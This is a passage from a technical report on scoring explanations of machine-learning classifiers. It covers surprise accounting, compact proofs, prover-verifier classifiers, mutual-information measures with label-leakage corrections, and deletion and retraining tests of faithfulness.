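The pattern of NOT gates covers 15 pairs of matching connections, with one connection in each pair from each half. In the 8 pairs that carry the original inputs, exactly one connection has a NOT gate. In the other 7 pairs, either both have one or neither does. Specifying this pattern takes 15 more bits. The pattern makes the two halves tend to disagree. The correlation between them is −1 at the inputs and shrinks by half at each layer, reaching −0.125 at the last gate. The probability of TRUE rises to 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.125 = 0.78125, which leaves about 91.17 bits.

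Finally, each AND gate in the top half is matched by an OR gate in the bottom half, and vice versa. The 7 pairs of gates add 7 bits. By De Morgan's laws, negating the inputs and swapping ANDs with ORs negates the output, so the bottom half always outputs the opposite of the top half. One of the two is always TRUE, so the OR of both is too. No surprise is left in the behaviour, and the total is 23 bits.

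The baseline here is the 256 bits of the empty explanation, which assumes a reader who gives each output even odds. A reader who already knows that the last gate is an OR starts at about 106 bits and learns nothing from the first explanation. The method can therefore account for what the reader already knew, but someone has to specify that knowledge.

ARC also suggests judging whether an explanation is complete by comparing its total with the amount of optimisation that went into producing the behaviour. In this example, the post's author chose the top half at random, made the bottom half its exact negation and joined them with an OR. If the author had picked all the gates at random, the 23 necessary matches would all have occurred with a probability of 1 in 2²³, or about 1 in 8 million. An explanation with a total of 23 bits accounts for all of this optimisation, so there is no reason to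 look for a better one.

The total does not improve evenly as an explanation becomes more complete. The pattern of NOT gates accounts for 15 of the final 23 bits, yet it improved the total by less than a tenth of a bit when ARC first added it. A small improvement may therefore mean that an explanation is unimportant, or that it is part of an important explanation that is still incomplete.

Surprise accounting resembles the minimum description length principle, under which the best model is the one that gives the shortest description of some data, counting the length of the model itself. But the shortest model of a circuit's outputs may not explain why the circuit produces them. For example, the shortest model of 256 TRUE outputs is a circuit that ignores its inputs and always outputs TRUE. This describes the outputs perfectly but does not explain why the original circuit, with its 15 AND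 and OR gates, produces them. Surprise accounting instead involves keeping the original circuit and looking for the features of it that make its behaviour unsurprising. Similarly, for the lender whose past decisions fit both "refuse for debt" and "refuse for debt or postcode", the shorter rule is the better summary of the files but may not be the rule in the classifier.

An explanation can score well without being a proof, as the observation about the OR gate does by removing more than half the surprise. ARC calls such accounts *heuristic explanations*. They rest on the assumption that parts of a model are unrelated unless someone has pointed out a connection, much as one might estimate that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros. For the models that find the largest number in a list, ARC's heuristic explanation gives estimates much closer to the true accuracy than the proved bounds are, because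 it estimates the leftover errors instead of assuming the worst case. But a heuristic estimate can be too high if the explanation has missed something, which cannot happen with a proof.

### Testing the evidence against an adversary

Compact proofs and surprise accounting deal with a model's behavior over all its inputs, while prover-verifier methods explain single decisions by giving a short list of features that supports the label. Prover-verifier methods do not apply to a classifier that a bank already has, because the developer must train a new one that sees only the listed features.

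In a Merlin-Arthur classifier, which Wäldchen and colleagues introduced, three networks train together. One network, Merlin, selects a few features of the input that should help the classifier, Arthur, find the right label. Another, Morgana, selects features that should mislead Arthur. Arthur does not know which of them made the selection, and may decline to answer. Two error rates summarise the outcome:

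- The *completeness* error, ε_c, is how often Arthur fails to give the right label from Merlin's features.
- The *soundness* error, ε_s, is how often Morgana gets Arthur to give a wrong label. Declining to answer does not count as an error here.

Without Morgana, Merlin and Arthur could develop a code. Merlin might show an applicant's postcode whenever the right answer is "approve" and her age whenever it is "refuse", whatever the postcode or age is. Arthur would always be right, but the features themselves would contain no evidence. Morgana can break this code by showing Arthur the postcode of someone whom the lender should refuse.

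Turan, Asadulla and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Concept Verifier*, restate the theorem that connects these error rates to information. Its central quantity is the precision, Pr, which is the probability that another input with the same selected features also has the same label. With two labels, taking the worse label for each error rate,

Pr ≥ 1 − ε_c − (κ/α)·ε_s / (1 − ε_c + (κ/α)·ε_s/B)

information about the label ≥ H(label) − H_b(Pr)

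H(label) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the features, which is 1 bit if the two labels are equally common. H_b(Pr) is the uncertainty about whether an event with probability Pr happens. B measures how unequal the label frequencies are. α measures how well Morgana finds misleading features compared with how well Merlin finds convincing ones. κ measures how strongly features can be concentrated in a few inputs of one class while spread over many inputs of the other. This imbalance would let Merlin use uninformative features without raising either error rate much.

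The information can range from zero to H(label), so the reference points are again built in. But the guarantee depends heavily on κ and α. Suppose the labels are equally common, both error rates are 2%, and α is 1. If κ is also 1, the precision is at least 96%, and the features carry at least 0.76 of the available 1 bit. With the same error rates, the guarantee falls to 0.30 bits if κ is 10 and to 0.02 bits if κ is 32.

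Turan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can, in general, estimate κ and α from data. They treat the theorem as motivation, and their experiments report completeness and soundness instead of estimating the bound. Their system, Neural Concept Verifier, uses concepts that people recognise, where earlier Merlin-Arthur classifiers used pixels. On ImageNet-1k, which has 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes, Merlin selects 32 concepts for each image. Arthur then gets the right label 67.0% of the time, and avoids a wrong label on 99.9% of Morgana's selections. The number of selected concepts is an upper limit on κ, so κ could be as high as 32, in which case small error rates would guarantee very little.

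High soundness is also easy to achieve, because a classifier that never answers is perfectly sound. The pixel version reached 96.3% soundness on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, but gave the right label only 15.3% of the time, so a reader needs both figures. Soundness depends on how strong the adversary is, and a better-trained Morgana might find misleading features that this one missed.

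Even a tight bound would concern the correct label, not the classifier's reasoning. Arthur can use only the features on the list, so the list reveals what the decision was based on, but not how Arthur combined 32 concepts or why Merlin, which sees all the concepts, selected these. Features can also be informative in the data but wrong in general. Turan and colleagues trained their system on synthetic images in which, for example, grey cubes went with one class. It got 99.4% of labels right on similar images and 94.2% on images without this coincidence. Good completeness and soundness on the first set would not have revealed the difference.

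### Objections to these scores

One worry is the amount of computation, since brute force quickly becomes impossible. For lists of 20 numbers, it would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, which Gross and colleagues estimate is 2⁷⁰ times the computation used to train the language model GPT-3. Their proof based on simpler lists establishes an average accuracy of 88.4% in under two minutes. Larger models are a more serious problem than longer inputs, because errors compound. The attention pattern in these small transformers is the product of several matrices. Approximating the product causes only a small error. But if one approximates each matrix separately and assumes that the errors combine in the worst possible way, the limit on the total error is orders of magnitude too large for the proof to establish anything.

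Gross and colleagues reply that difficulties with proofs are difficulties with understanding, and that they are offering a way to measure understanding, not to increase it. This is only partly convincing, because they themselves suspect that there is often no short, humanly understandable reason why small errors fail to add up. If so, someone could know every important fact about a model and still be unable to prove a useful bound. ARC concludes that proofs are too strict for large networks. A tight bound from a short proof is therefore strong evidence for an explanation, but the lack of one is only weak evidence against it.

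Another objection is that the scores depend on the language of the explanation. The count of 23 bits for ARC's circuit is based on treating each gate as equally likely to be an AND or an OR, independently of the others. Someone who expects half of all circuits to have a bottom half that negates the top would need only 2 bits, 1 for that pattern and 1 for the last gate. The choice of language matters less for very long explanations, because any general-purpose language can define the terms of another in a fixed number of extra bits, but it can change the result completely for short ones. The sensible remedy is to fix the language and the assumptions before scoring anything, and to publish them with the score.

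Proof length is less open to this objection. Gross and colleagues count arithmetic operations, and accept any proof system in which the time to check a proof grows in proportion to its length. But the number of operations a computer performs is a poor guide to how much effort a person needs. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026), which measures an explanation's quality by its description length, acknowledges that standard measures of complexity assume unlimited computing power and so model human readers badly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *Evaluating explanations* (2025), consider compact proofs promising because they reflect many of the virtues that philosophers look for in an explanation. They also say the field still needs a clear definition of simplicity.

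Finally, some behaviour may have no short explanation. A network that has memorised unrelated facts may contain nothing but a list of them. ARC considers a lookup table a good enough explanation in this case, provided that no other explanation has a lower total. The total will be high, as it should be for a model with so little structure. In practice, though, nobody can tell whether a high total means that there is no pattern or that people have failed to find it. The circuit was an exception because the person scoring the explanation had also built the circuit.

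*Competing with sampling* (2025), a later ARC paper, proposes a test that avoids some of this difficulty. One can estimate a model's average output by running it on, say, 500 random inputs. ARC asks whether an algorithm that has the explanation can estimate the average at least as accurately, using no more computing time than those 500 runs. Random sampling can serve as the reference point for any model that one can run.

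Under this test, an explanation does not have to account for pure chance. For example, a circuit might have 100 inputs, of which only 10 matter, and happen to output 1 on 49% of the 1,024 combinations of those 10. The explanation should state that only 10 inputs matter. There is no deeper reason for the 49%, so the algorithm can find it by trying the combinations. Someone could cheat by writing the average into the explanation, so ARC requires the algorithm to answer questions drawn at random from a large set.

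The proposal is of limited use to the inspector for two reasons. First, the algorithm has to deduce its estimate from the model's structure, but ARC has no formal definition of what counts as doing so. Second, the explanation is meant for the algorithm to use. ARC expects explanations of neural networks to be perhaps as large as the networks and just as incomprehensible to people, so an explanation could get an excellent score without anyone learning anything from it.

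### How far the methods had come by 2026

Researchers have slowly extended compact proofs beyond attention. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) studies a transformer's other main component, the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), in models that do clock-style arithmetic. Its goal is to compute bounds on an MLP's behavior in time proportional to the number of weights, without running the MLP on every input.

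Researchers wrote each of these proofs by hand for a particular model and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a way to generate them from a crosscoder, a second network that learns to describe the activity in many layers of a model as a combination of features. The proof treats each feature separately, so its error depends on how much the features interact. On a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, the strongest feature accounted for an average of 30% of the total feature input at each MLP neuron. Penalizing interactions during training raised this to 80% but increased the crosscoder's reconstruction error by about 20%. The resulting bounds are informative for single MLP layers, but for the whole model they are still too loose to rule anything out.

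In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) apply automatic verification to GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Researchers often interpret such a model by replacing one of its layers with a stand-in that has readable labels for its features. Ladner and Althoff calculate a guaranteed limit on how far the stand-in can differ from the real layer when someone replaces words in a sentence with synonyms. The limit grows so large in later layers that they doubt the labels mean much there. Training one stand-in to do better under verification reduced the limit by about 90%. Even then, only two or three of the 20 most active features were guaranteed to stay in the top 20 after such replacements. Some of this instability comes from GPT-2 itself, whose next-word prediction changed after 21% of single-synonym replacements. The verifiers cannot yet handle the full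 model, so each guarantee covers one layer and a set of possible inputs to that layer.

Neural Concept Verifier works on far more realistic data than any of these, but without a calculated guarantee. ARC has instead moved towards simpler problems, where theory can make progress. In 2025 it reported an algorithm that competes with sampling at estimating the size of a region bounded by random planes. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), the organisation's executive director notes that nobody can yet analyse how GPT-5.6 works and predict how often it will solve simple, randomly generated mathematics problems, although anyone can measure this rate. The director thinks such behaviour very likely has a good explanation, but that the chance that finding one is tractable is below 50%. The director also gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work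 obsolete.

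## Statistical measures of the information in an explanation

Anyone who can run a large classifier can collect thousands of its decisions, each with an explanation, and measure how closely the explanations are associated with the decisions, even though nobody can yet prove useful bounds for a classifier that large. The standard measure is mutual information, which works for highlighted words, written reasons and importance scores. The hard part is choosing what the explanation should be informative about.

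### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy is the average surprise in an outcome. For a label Y that takes each value y with probability p(y), it is

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) · log₂ p(y)

If a lender approves half its applicants, each decision has an entropy of 1 bit. If it approves 95%, the entropy drops to 0.29 bits, because "approve" is nearly always a correct guess.

Mutual information is the amount by which an explanation E lowers the entropy, on average:

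I(Y; E) = H(Y) − H(Y | E)

Suppose the first lender's explanations mention debt for half the applicants, and it refuses 75% of those applicants and 25% of the others. A reader who knows whether the explanation mentions debt can guess the decision correctly three times in four. This knowledge reduces the entropy of the decision from 1 bit to 0.81 bits, so the explanation carries 0.19 bits about the decision. Mutual information cannot exceed H(Y), so no explanation can carry more than 0.29 bits about the second lender's decisions.

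### Input, output and rule

Suppose a lender approves everyone who passes on income, regardless of debt. Half the applicants pass on income and half pass on debt, independently. A reader who has seen no applications or decisions thinks the lender is equally likely to use only income or only debt.

| Explanation sent to each applicant | Bits about the application | Bits about the decision | Bits about the rule |
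|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of both results, income and debt | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| The debt result | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "We approved you" or "We refused you" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| "Only income counts" | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Only the last explanation describes the classifier, and it scores zero in the first two columns because it is the same for every applicant. A constant has zero entropy, so its mutual information with any variable is also zero.

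Most statistical measures use only the first two columns, which require data from just one classifier. Filling in the third requires specifying which other classifiers were possible and how likely each was. One source of candidates is a Rashomon set, a collection of different models that fit the data about equally well. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) examines whether explanations can tell such models apart.

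### Explanations as a communication channel

*Learning to Explain* (2018) uses mutual information to produce explanations, by choosing the features of each input that share the most information with the model's response. Zhu and Rudzicz use mutual information to score explanations in *Measuring Information in Text Explanations* (2023). They treat an explanation E as a message that passes through two channels, one from the input X and one from the label Y. They call the mutual information I(X; E) the explanation's *relevance* and I(Y; E) its *predictive informativeness*.

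Zhu and Rudzicz count high relevance as good, because an explanation closely tied to the input is less likely to contain invented details. However, a copy of the whole application would have the highest possible relevance. *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability* (2020) had already proposed the same pair of measures, but it treated *low* information about the input as better, as a sign of simplicity. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, also lists lower values as better. A score for I(X; E) therefore means little unless it is clear whether higher or lower is better.

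Both quantities are hard to compute for text, so Zhu and Rudzicz first turn each text into a list of about a thousand numbers, called an embedding. They then estimate relevance with a method called InfoNCE. A small model gets a batch of N inputs and N explanations and has to match them up:

estimated I(X; E) = log N − average matching loss

The estimate is log N minus the model's loss, where N is the batch size. It is zero for a model that guesses at random and log N for one that matches perfectly. The estimate is a lower bound on the mutual information, and with a batch of 64 it cannot exceed 6 bits.

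For informativeness they use V-information, which *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) introduced to allow for limits on the reader. An encrypted message can have high mutual information with an enemy's plans and still be useless to someone who can't decrypt it. V-information counts only what a chosen family V of predictors can extract:

I_V(E → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | E)

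Here H_V(Y | E) is the lowest average of −log f[E](y) that any predictor f in V achieves, where f[E](y) is the probability f assigns to the actual label y given the explanation E. H_V(Y) is the same quantity without an explanation. If V contains every possible predictor, V-information equals mutual information.

V-information suits explanations better in one respect. An explanation adds nothing for the ideal physician in Guo and colleagues' theorem, but it can add *usable* information for a limited reader, as decrypting a message does. The drawback is that the score depends on V as well as on the explanation.

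An experiment by Zhu and Rudzicz shows how much the estimate can depend on the choice of embedding. They used e-SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The explanations were words highlighted by people and sentences written by ChatGPT. For the same highlighted words, the estimated relevance was about 4.9 bits with OpenAI's embedding and less than 0.1 bits with one from RoBERTa, an older language model.

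The informativeness of ChatGPT's sentences was estimated at about 0.05 bits with RoBERTa and slightly below zero with OpenAI's embedding. Three equally common labels would allow up to 1.6 bits. These estimates are probably far too low, because ChatGPT knew the correct label and had to justify it, so its sentences should usually reveal the label. The negative estimate is also impossible as a true value, since mutual information can't be below zero. Zhu and Rudzicz suggest that highly correlated embedding dimensions may reduce how much information the channel can carry.

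Under two of the embeddings, overlap with the input in words and meaning explained 57–60% of the variation in the relevance scores of ChatGPT's sentences. Another language model's ratings of the reasoning explained at most about a fifth of the variation in informativeness scores. The experiment did not involve a classifier whose reasoning needed explaining, so even a perfect estimate would have been about the dataset's labels.

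### Label leakage

According to a catalogue of evaluation measures kept by DFKI, a German AI research centre, high mutual information between an explanation and the output is a sign that the explanation reflects and covers the model's relevant reasoning. The third row of the table, "We refused you", is a counterexample. It leaves no uncertainty about the decision, so H(Y | E) is zero and I(Y; E) equals H(Y), the highest possible value, but it contains nothing about the reasoning.

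Label leakage occurs when an explanation scores well because it reveals the answer, whether or not it describes the reasoning. It can be much less obvious than a restated decision. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes a system that highlights a full stop whenever its prediction is positive and a comma whenever it is negative. Anyone who knows this code can recover every prediction from the punctuation. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage for Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) gives an exact definition for methods that select features. Such a method has no label leakage if, given the values of the selected features, learning that the method selected them does not change the probability of any label.

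Leakage can also be partial. *Don't be fooled* (2023) proves that explaining only the predicted class can omit features that count against that class, making the prediction look more certain than it is.

For selected features, *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) offers a correction called EVAL-X, which helps detect explainers that encode the label in their choice of features. It trains a separate model to predict the true label from randomly masked inputs, then gives that model only the selected features. Because the model isn't trained on the explainer's selections, it can use a selected full stop only as ordinary evidence about the label, not as a code for it. If its accuracy is much lower than the original system's, the explanation was probably a code.

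Written explanations need a different correction, because they can state the label in ordinary words. Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, give an explanation credit only for what it adds to a restatement of the question and answer. For the question "Where can personal mushrooms be kept fresh?" and the answer "refrigerator", the restatement is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." One language model predicts the label from the restatement b alone, and another predicts it from b and the explanation r:

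REV = log g[r, b](y) − log g′[b](y)

Here g and g′ are the probabilities the two models assign to the label. If the explanation raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.8, REV is log₂(0.8/0.5), or about 0.68 bits. A negative score means the explanation makes the label less likely.

On ECQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, REV ranked four sources of explanations in the same order as human raters did. It also gave low scores to the human explanations in e-SNLI, many of which follow a template such as "A implies B". But REV does not measure whether an explanation is factual or whether the answer is right. When Chen and colleagues applied it to chain-of-thought reasoning, GPT-3 answered 77% of questions correctly and Google's LaMDA 59%, but LaMDA had the slightly higher average REV score, 0.99 compared with 0.92.

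REV's baseline fails when the restatement already reveals the label, because the explanation can then add almost no information about it. A restated true-or-false question usually reveals whether the answer was "true", whereas the mushroom sentence doesn't reveal which word was the answer. *RORA* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this failure on StrategyQA, a set of true-or-false questions that take several steps to answer, and proposed a measure that removes leaked labels more directly.

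RORA first trains a small, crude model to predict the label from the explanation alone, and marks the words that model relies on most. A text generator then rewrites those words to suit each possible label. Finally, RORA trains an evaluator to predict well on both the original and rewritten explanations, which forces it to ignore the marked words. The score is the V-information that the explanation still provides about the label, given the question.

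| Explanation of a true-or-false answer | REV | RORA without its corrections | RORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant facts collected by people | −0.038 | 0.121 | 0.115 |
| The same facts, plus the answer | 0.145 | 0.673 | 0.119 |
| The answer alone | 0.147 | 0.673 | 0.038 |
| The question and answer as one statement | −0.005 | 0.505 | 0.043 |

Without corrections, stating the answer scores 0.673, close to the maximum of ln 2 (about 0.69) for a true-or-false question with equally likely answers. With corrections, adding the answer to the facts barely changes the score. RORA also had a correlation of 0.36 with people's ratings of individual explanations, compared with 0.05 for REV, though 0.36 is still modest agreement. Researchers who use language models as readers of explanations face the same leakage.

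Even with these corrections, the scores measure information about the label, not about the rule that produced it. Suppose a lender refuses people based only on their postcode, and everyone from a rejected postcode also has high debts. The explanation "Your debts are too high" is then good evidence that the lender refused someone, and it does not restate the decision, so it could score highly on RORA even though the lender never looks at debt.

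### Measuring where an answer came from

One way to avoid this problem is to replace the label with a fact about how the model reached it. Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025) did this in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, using questions that a language model could answer either from memory or from a given passage. For example, a model that remembers that the football club Newport County is based in Newport reads a passage that says the club is based in Ankara. The model's answer shows which source it used, and the test is whether the explanation's highlights show this too.

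The highlights give each word in the passage an importance score, and the researchers keep the five highest. They then calculate the normalised mutual information between those scores and the source of the answer:

NMI = I(Y; E) / H(Y)

Here Y is the source, either "passage" or "memory". A value of 0.2 means the scores remove 20% of the uncertainty about the source. Dividing by H(Y) makes results comparable between models that rely on the passage to different degrees. Sun explains in a thesis that the estimate comes from comparing examples with their nearest neighbours, and that keeping three or nine scores gives similar results.

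Sun and colleagues tested five models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on four datasets. When the passage contradicted the model's memory, deleting words one at a time and recording the effect typically removed about 19.8% of the uncertainty about which source the model had used. A clue that was right three times in four would remove roughly as much if both sources were equally common. MechLight, a new method that highlights the words used by one influential attention head, removed about 16.5%. Integrated Gradients and ordinary attention scores removed only about 9%, although both do well on standard tests of faithfulness. When the model had to choose between two passages, MechLight removed 24.9%.

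These scores come closer to measuring information about reasoning than the scores for written explanations do, but leakage is still possible. MechLight picks the head that favours whichever answer the model gave, so it may pick different heads for answers from memory and from the passage, and part of its score could come from that choice. The estimate can also overfit, so the researchers added a second measure. A simple model predicts each source after training only on earlier examples, and the score is the average number of bits it needs. The two measures showed similar trends.

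### How many queries an explanation needs

Information also has to flow from the classifier to the explanation method. LIME and KernelSHAP, a common approximation of SHAP, query the classifier with random sets of features masked and use the outputs to work out which features matter. *The Query Channel* treats the explanation as a message and each query as one use of a noisy channel.

If exactly k of d features matter and every such set is equally likely, identifying the right set takes

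H(S) = log₂ (d choose k) bits

There are 66 possible sets of 2 features out of 12, so identifying the right one takes about 6 bits. For 2 out of 120, it takes 12.8 bits. If a query could supply at most half a bit, an explainer would need about 12 queries in the first case and 26 in the second. The paper proves that when the bits required per query exceed the channel's capacity, the probability of error approaches 1 as the problem grows, whatever the method. Below capacity, a method that compares every possible set can succeed, at least for a linear model with Gaussian noise.

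In simulations with 12 features, the exhaustive method began to succeed at about the predicted number of queries. A LIME-style method needed more queries, and a KernelSHAP-style method needed the most. A second experiment used a photograph of an astronaut and a simulated model that responded only to the face. With 800 queries, an explanation that used about 60 larger regions found the face, but one that treated about 10,000 pixels separately did not.

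This gives a practical reason to ask for coarser explanations when queries are limited. The exact thresholds are less certain. An ordinary classifier always gives the same answer for the same input, so most of the "noise" is its departure from a linear approximation. The paper treats that departure as Gaussian noise and notes that this gives a lower bound on capacity, so fewer queries might be enough. Recovering the approximation also doesn't guarantee that it describes the classifier well.

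### The value of an explanation for a decision

Guo and colleagues measure an explanation in payoffs instead of bits. They first specify a decision: the unknown state of the world, the available actions and the payoff for each action in each state. In their biopsy example, a biopsy that finds disease is worth 1, a needless biopsy 0, and no biopsy 0.5. Let R(V) be the average payoff of an ideal reasoner who sees V and knows how V relates to the state. They define three values:

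- *Theoretic value*: R(all the case information) − R(nothing). This is the most that anyone could gain from using the information well.
- *Human-complementary value*: R(all the case information) − R(the person's unaided decision). This is the part of the potential gain that people's own decisions do not already capture.
- *Behavioural value*: people's average payoff with the explanation − their average payoff without it.

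The theoretic value is the same for every explanation, so it shows only whether explanations could help with the task at all. To compare explanations, Guo and colleagues calculate the value of each on its own, R(explanation) − R(nothing). On a set of chest X-ray records, the theoretic value was about 0.12, or a quarter of the payoff without any information. Similar past cases had more value on their own than LIME or SHAP scores, but all three had far less than the theoretic value.

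Guo and colleagues then reanalysed two experiments with people. In one, participants judged whether hotel reviews were fake. Highlighted words raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points and similar examples by 8, but randomly highlighted words also raised it by 7, and the uncertainty ranges overlap. Random highlights contain no information about the classifier, so better decisions are weak evidence that an explanation was informative about it. In the other experiment, participants judged whether product reviews were positive, and the explanations changed their accuracy by between −2 and +1 points. This is consistent with the analysis, which found that those explanations added little to what people's own decisions already reflected.

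All of these values depend on the task. Suppose the inspector who asks whether a lender uses postcodes initially considers yes and no equally likely, and gets 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. Being told whether postcode counts raises her expected payoff from 0.5 to 1, while being told "with a lower income we would have refused you" leaves it at 0.5. If people can't agree on the payoffs, Guo and colleagues suggest calculating the values for a range of them, though someone must still choose the state.

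When the state is a fact about the model, the method measures something close to informativeness in this report's sense. In a third demonstration, the language model Qwen3-14B stood in for a human auditor and judged whether a model's training data had included toxic comments. The explanations listed up to five features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into simpler parts. An ideal reasoner would get nearly all the available value from the first three features. Qwen's accuracy did not improve with one or two features, and rose by only 2 points with three and 4 points with five.

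## Experiments that change the input or the model

A lender's classifier might reject applicants for their postcodes while its explanation cites their debts. If high debts and those postcodes always occur together, the lender's records cannot show that the explanation is wrong. Anyone who can run the classifier can show this by raising an approved applicant's debts and seeing that the approval stands. These experiments use the model's responses as a substitute for its unknown reasoning. The experimenter can change the input, the model's weights or, to test a proposed mechanism, a single internal component.

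### Removing or keeping what an explanation highlights

The most common test deletes whatever the explanation calls important, or deletes everything else, and records how the output changes. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, turned these two versions into standard scores for text classifiers. Let x be the text, r the words that the explanation selects, and m the probability that the model gives to the label it predicted for the full text. Then

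comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

High comprehensiveness means the prediction depended on the selected words. Lower sufficiency is better, because a low value means the selected words alone nearly reproduce the prediction.

Suppose a classifier gives the review "The plot is thin but the acting is wonderful" a 0.90 probability of being positive, and the explanation selects "wonderful". Without that word the probability falls to 0.35, and with only that word it is 0.85. Comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55 and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05, so the explanation does well on both.

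A word can also do well on one score and badly on the other, because it can be enough for a prediction without being necessary. In "A wonderful film with superb acting", deleting "wonderful" might lower the probability only from 0.90 to 0.88, because "superb" is still there. Comprehensiveness is then 0.02, even if "wonderful" alone still gives a probability of 0.85.

An explanation that selects the entire text has a perfect sufficiency of 0 and usually a high comprehensiveness, but the reader learns nothing about which words mattered. Scores are therefore comparable only between explanations of similar length. DeYoung and colleagues also average each score over several lengths, from the top 1% of words to the top 50%. They present both scores as a starting point and consider how to measure faithfulness an open question.

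### Inputs unlike anything in training

If a classifier was trained only on whole reviews, its confidence may fall when key words are cut out because it was using those words as evidence, or because the shortened review is unlike its training data.

This second effect can be large. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with a constant colour. The accuracy of a standard image classifier fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but new models trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels still contained most of what a classifier needs, so the original model failed mainly because the altered images were unfamiliar.

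A developer can exploit the same weakness. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* describes a wrapper that detects when someone has removed words from a text and reports low confidence in the original label. On a dataset of articles about medical trials, the wrapper raised the comprehensiveness of randomly chosen words from 0.05 to 0.65, while LIME's explanations scored 0.16 without it. The classifier's performance on complete texts did not change. A high score is therefore very weak evidence of a good explanation when a developer has tuned the model for the test.

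Comparisons between honestly built models are also hard to interpret. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) compares classifiers of European Court of Human Rights cases trained with and without a penalty meant to reduce stereotyping. The penalty worsened the sufficiency of SHAP explanations in all five training runs, while accuracy and measured fairness stayed about the same. A penalty built from shuffled word pairs had the same effect. The researchers conclude that explanation quality can't be used as a measure of fairness, which seems right. But it's unclear whether SHAP described the penalised model less well or whether that model was worse at handling texts cut down to a few words.

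### Retraining after the removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed a fix called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". An explanation method scores every pixel of every training and test image. The experimenter replaces the highest-scoring 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels with the average colour, then trains five new models from scratch on each set of altered images. The better the method is at finding important pixels, the faster accuracy should fall. A random ranking and a simple edge detector are the baselines because neither depends on the model.

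A test on a small artificial dataset shows the error that retraining corrects. Only 4 of the dataset's 16 features were informative, and the 12 useless ones were removed first, as the worst possible ranking would have it. Without retraining, accuracy still fell quickly, which made that ranking look good. When the model was retrained, accuracy held until all 12 were gone.

On three large sets of photographs, plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than the random ranking. Guided backpropagation is a gradient method that blocks negative signals on their way back through the network. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which each combine many noisy gradient maps, did far better. The classic version of SmoothGrad also combines maps, by taking a plain average, but it did worse than a single map.

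One limitation of ROAR, which Hooker and colleagues acknowledge, is that the retrained models are not the model that the explanation was about. *GANMEX* (2020) notes that the result better reflects whether a method finds the key features of the dataset. Suppose the lender that uses only postcodes has files in which debt carries the same information. The correct explanation picks out postcode, but once the experimenter removes postcode, the retrained model switches to debt and is just as accurate, so ROAR gives the explanation no credit. Hooker and colleagues suggest watching for a sudden drop in accuracy once every redundant feature has gone. That works only if the explanation also ranks debt highly, which a faithful explanation has no basis for doing because the original model doesn't use debt.

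A better ROAR score does not by itself show that an attribution map contains more information about the classifier. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) altered attribution maps by fixed rules that used neither the model nor the data. A theorem called the data processing inequality implies that such changes cannot add information about the model, yet they often improved the ROAR score. Song and colleagues trace this to a bias towards blurry maps, which they observed on three image datasets. Blurring may help because whole patches of the image are then removed, so the retrained model cannot use neighbouring pixels to recover what is missing.

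### Making smaller changes

Another repair keeps the original model and makes changes small enough that the input still resembles the training data. *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2023) introduces it for classifiers of graphs, which are networks of nodes and edges. In a molecule, the nodes are atoms and the edges are chemical bonds, and an explanation selects a few of the edges. In one standard dataset, the accepted reason for labelling a molecule as mutagenic is a group of one nitrogen and two oxygen atoms. That explanation has only two edges, and a classifier trained on whole molecules has had little training on inputs like that.

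The usual measures for graphs, Fid+ and Fid−, correspond to comprehensiveness and sufficiency. The robust versions remove edges at random, each with a probability of 10%:

robust Fid+ = average of P(graph) − P(graph after removing some of the explanation's edges)

robust Fid− = average of P(graph) − P(graph after removing some of the *other* edges)

P is the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct label. A good explanation has a high Fid+ and a low Fid−. Raising the 10% to 100% restores the original measures, and lowering it to 0% leaves every graph intact, so both scores are always zero.

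To test the measures, Zheng and colleagues used datasets in which a known pattern of edges determines the label. They corrupted this pattern by different amounts, treated the results as explanations, and checked whether the scores got worse as the explanations differed more from the original pattern. For Fid+, the ideal rank correlation with that difference is −1. In seven of the eight combinations of classifier and dataset, the robust version's correlation was between −0.99 and −1, while the original's ranged from −1 to 0.23.

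In the eighth combination the correlation was +1, so robust Fid+ gave its best scores to the worst explanations. Zheng and colleagues suspect that this classifier had not generalised well. If so, the measure may not be at fault, because the distances are from the pattern that determined the labels, and a classifier that never learned that pattern must be using something else. However, selecting the whole graph still gets the best possible scores, a definite weakness that the researchers describe as inherent to these measures.

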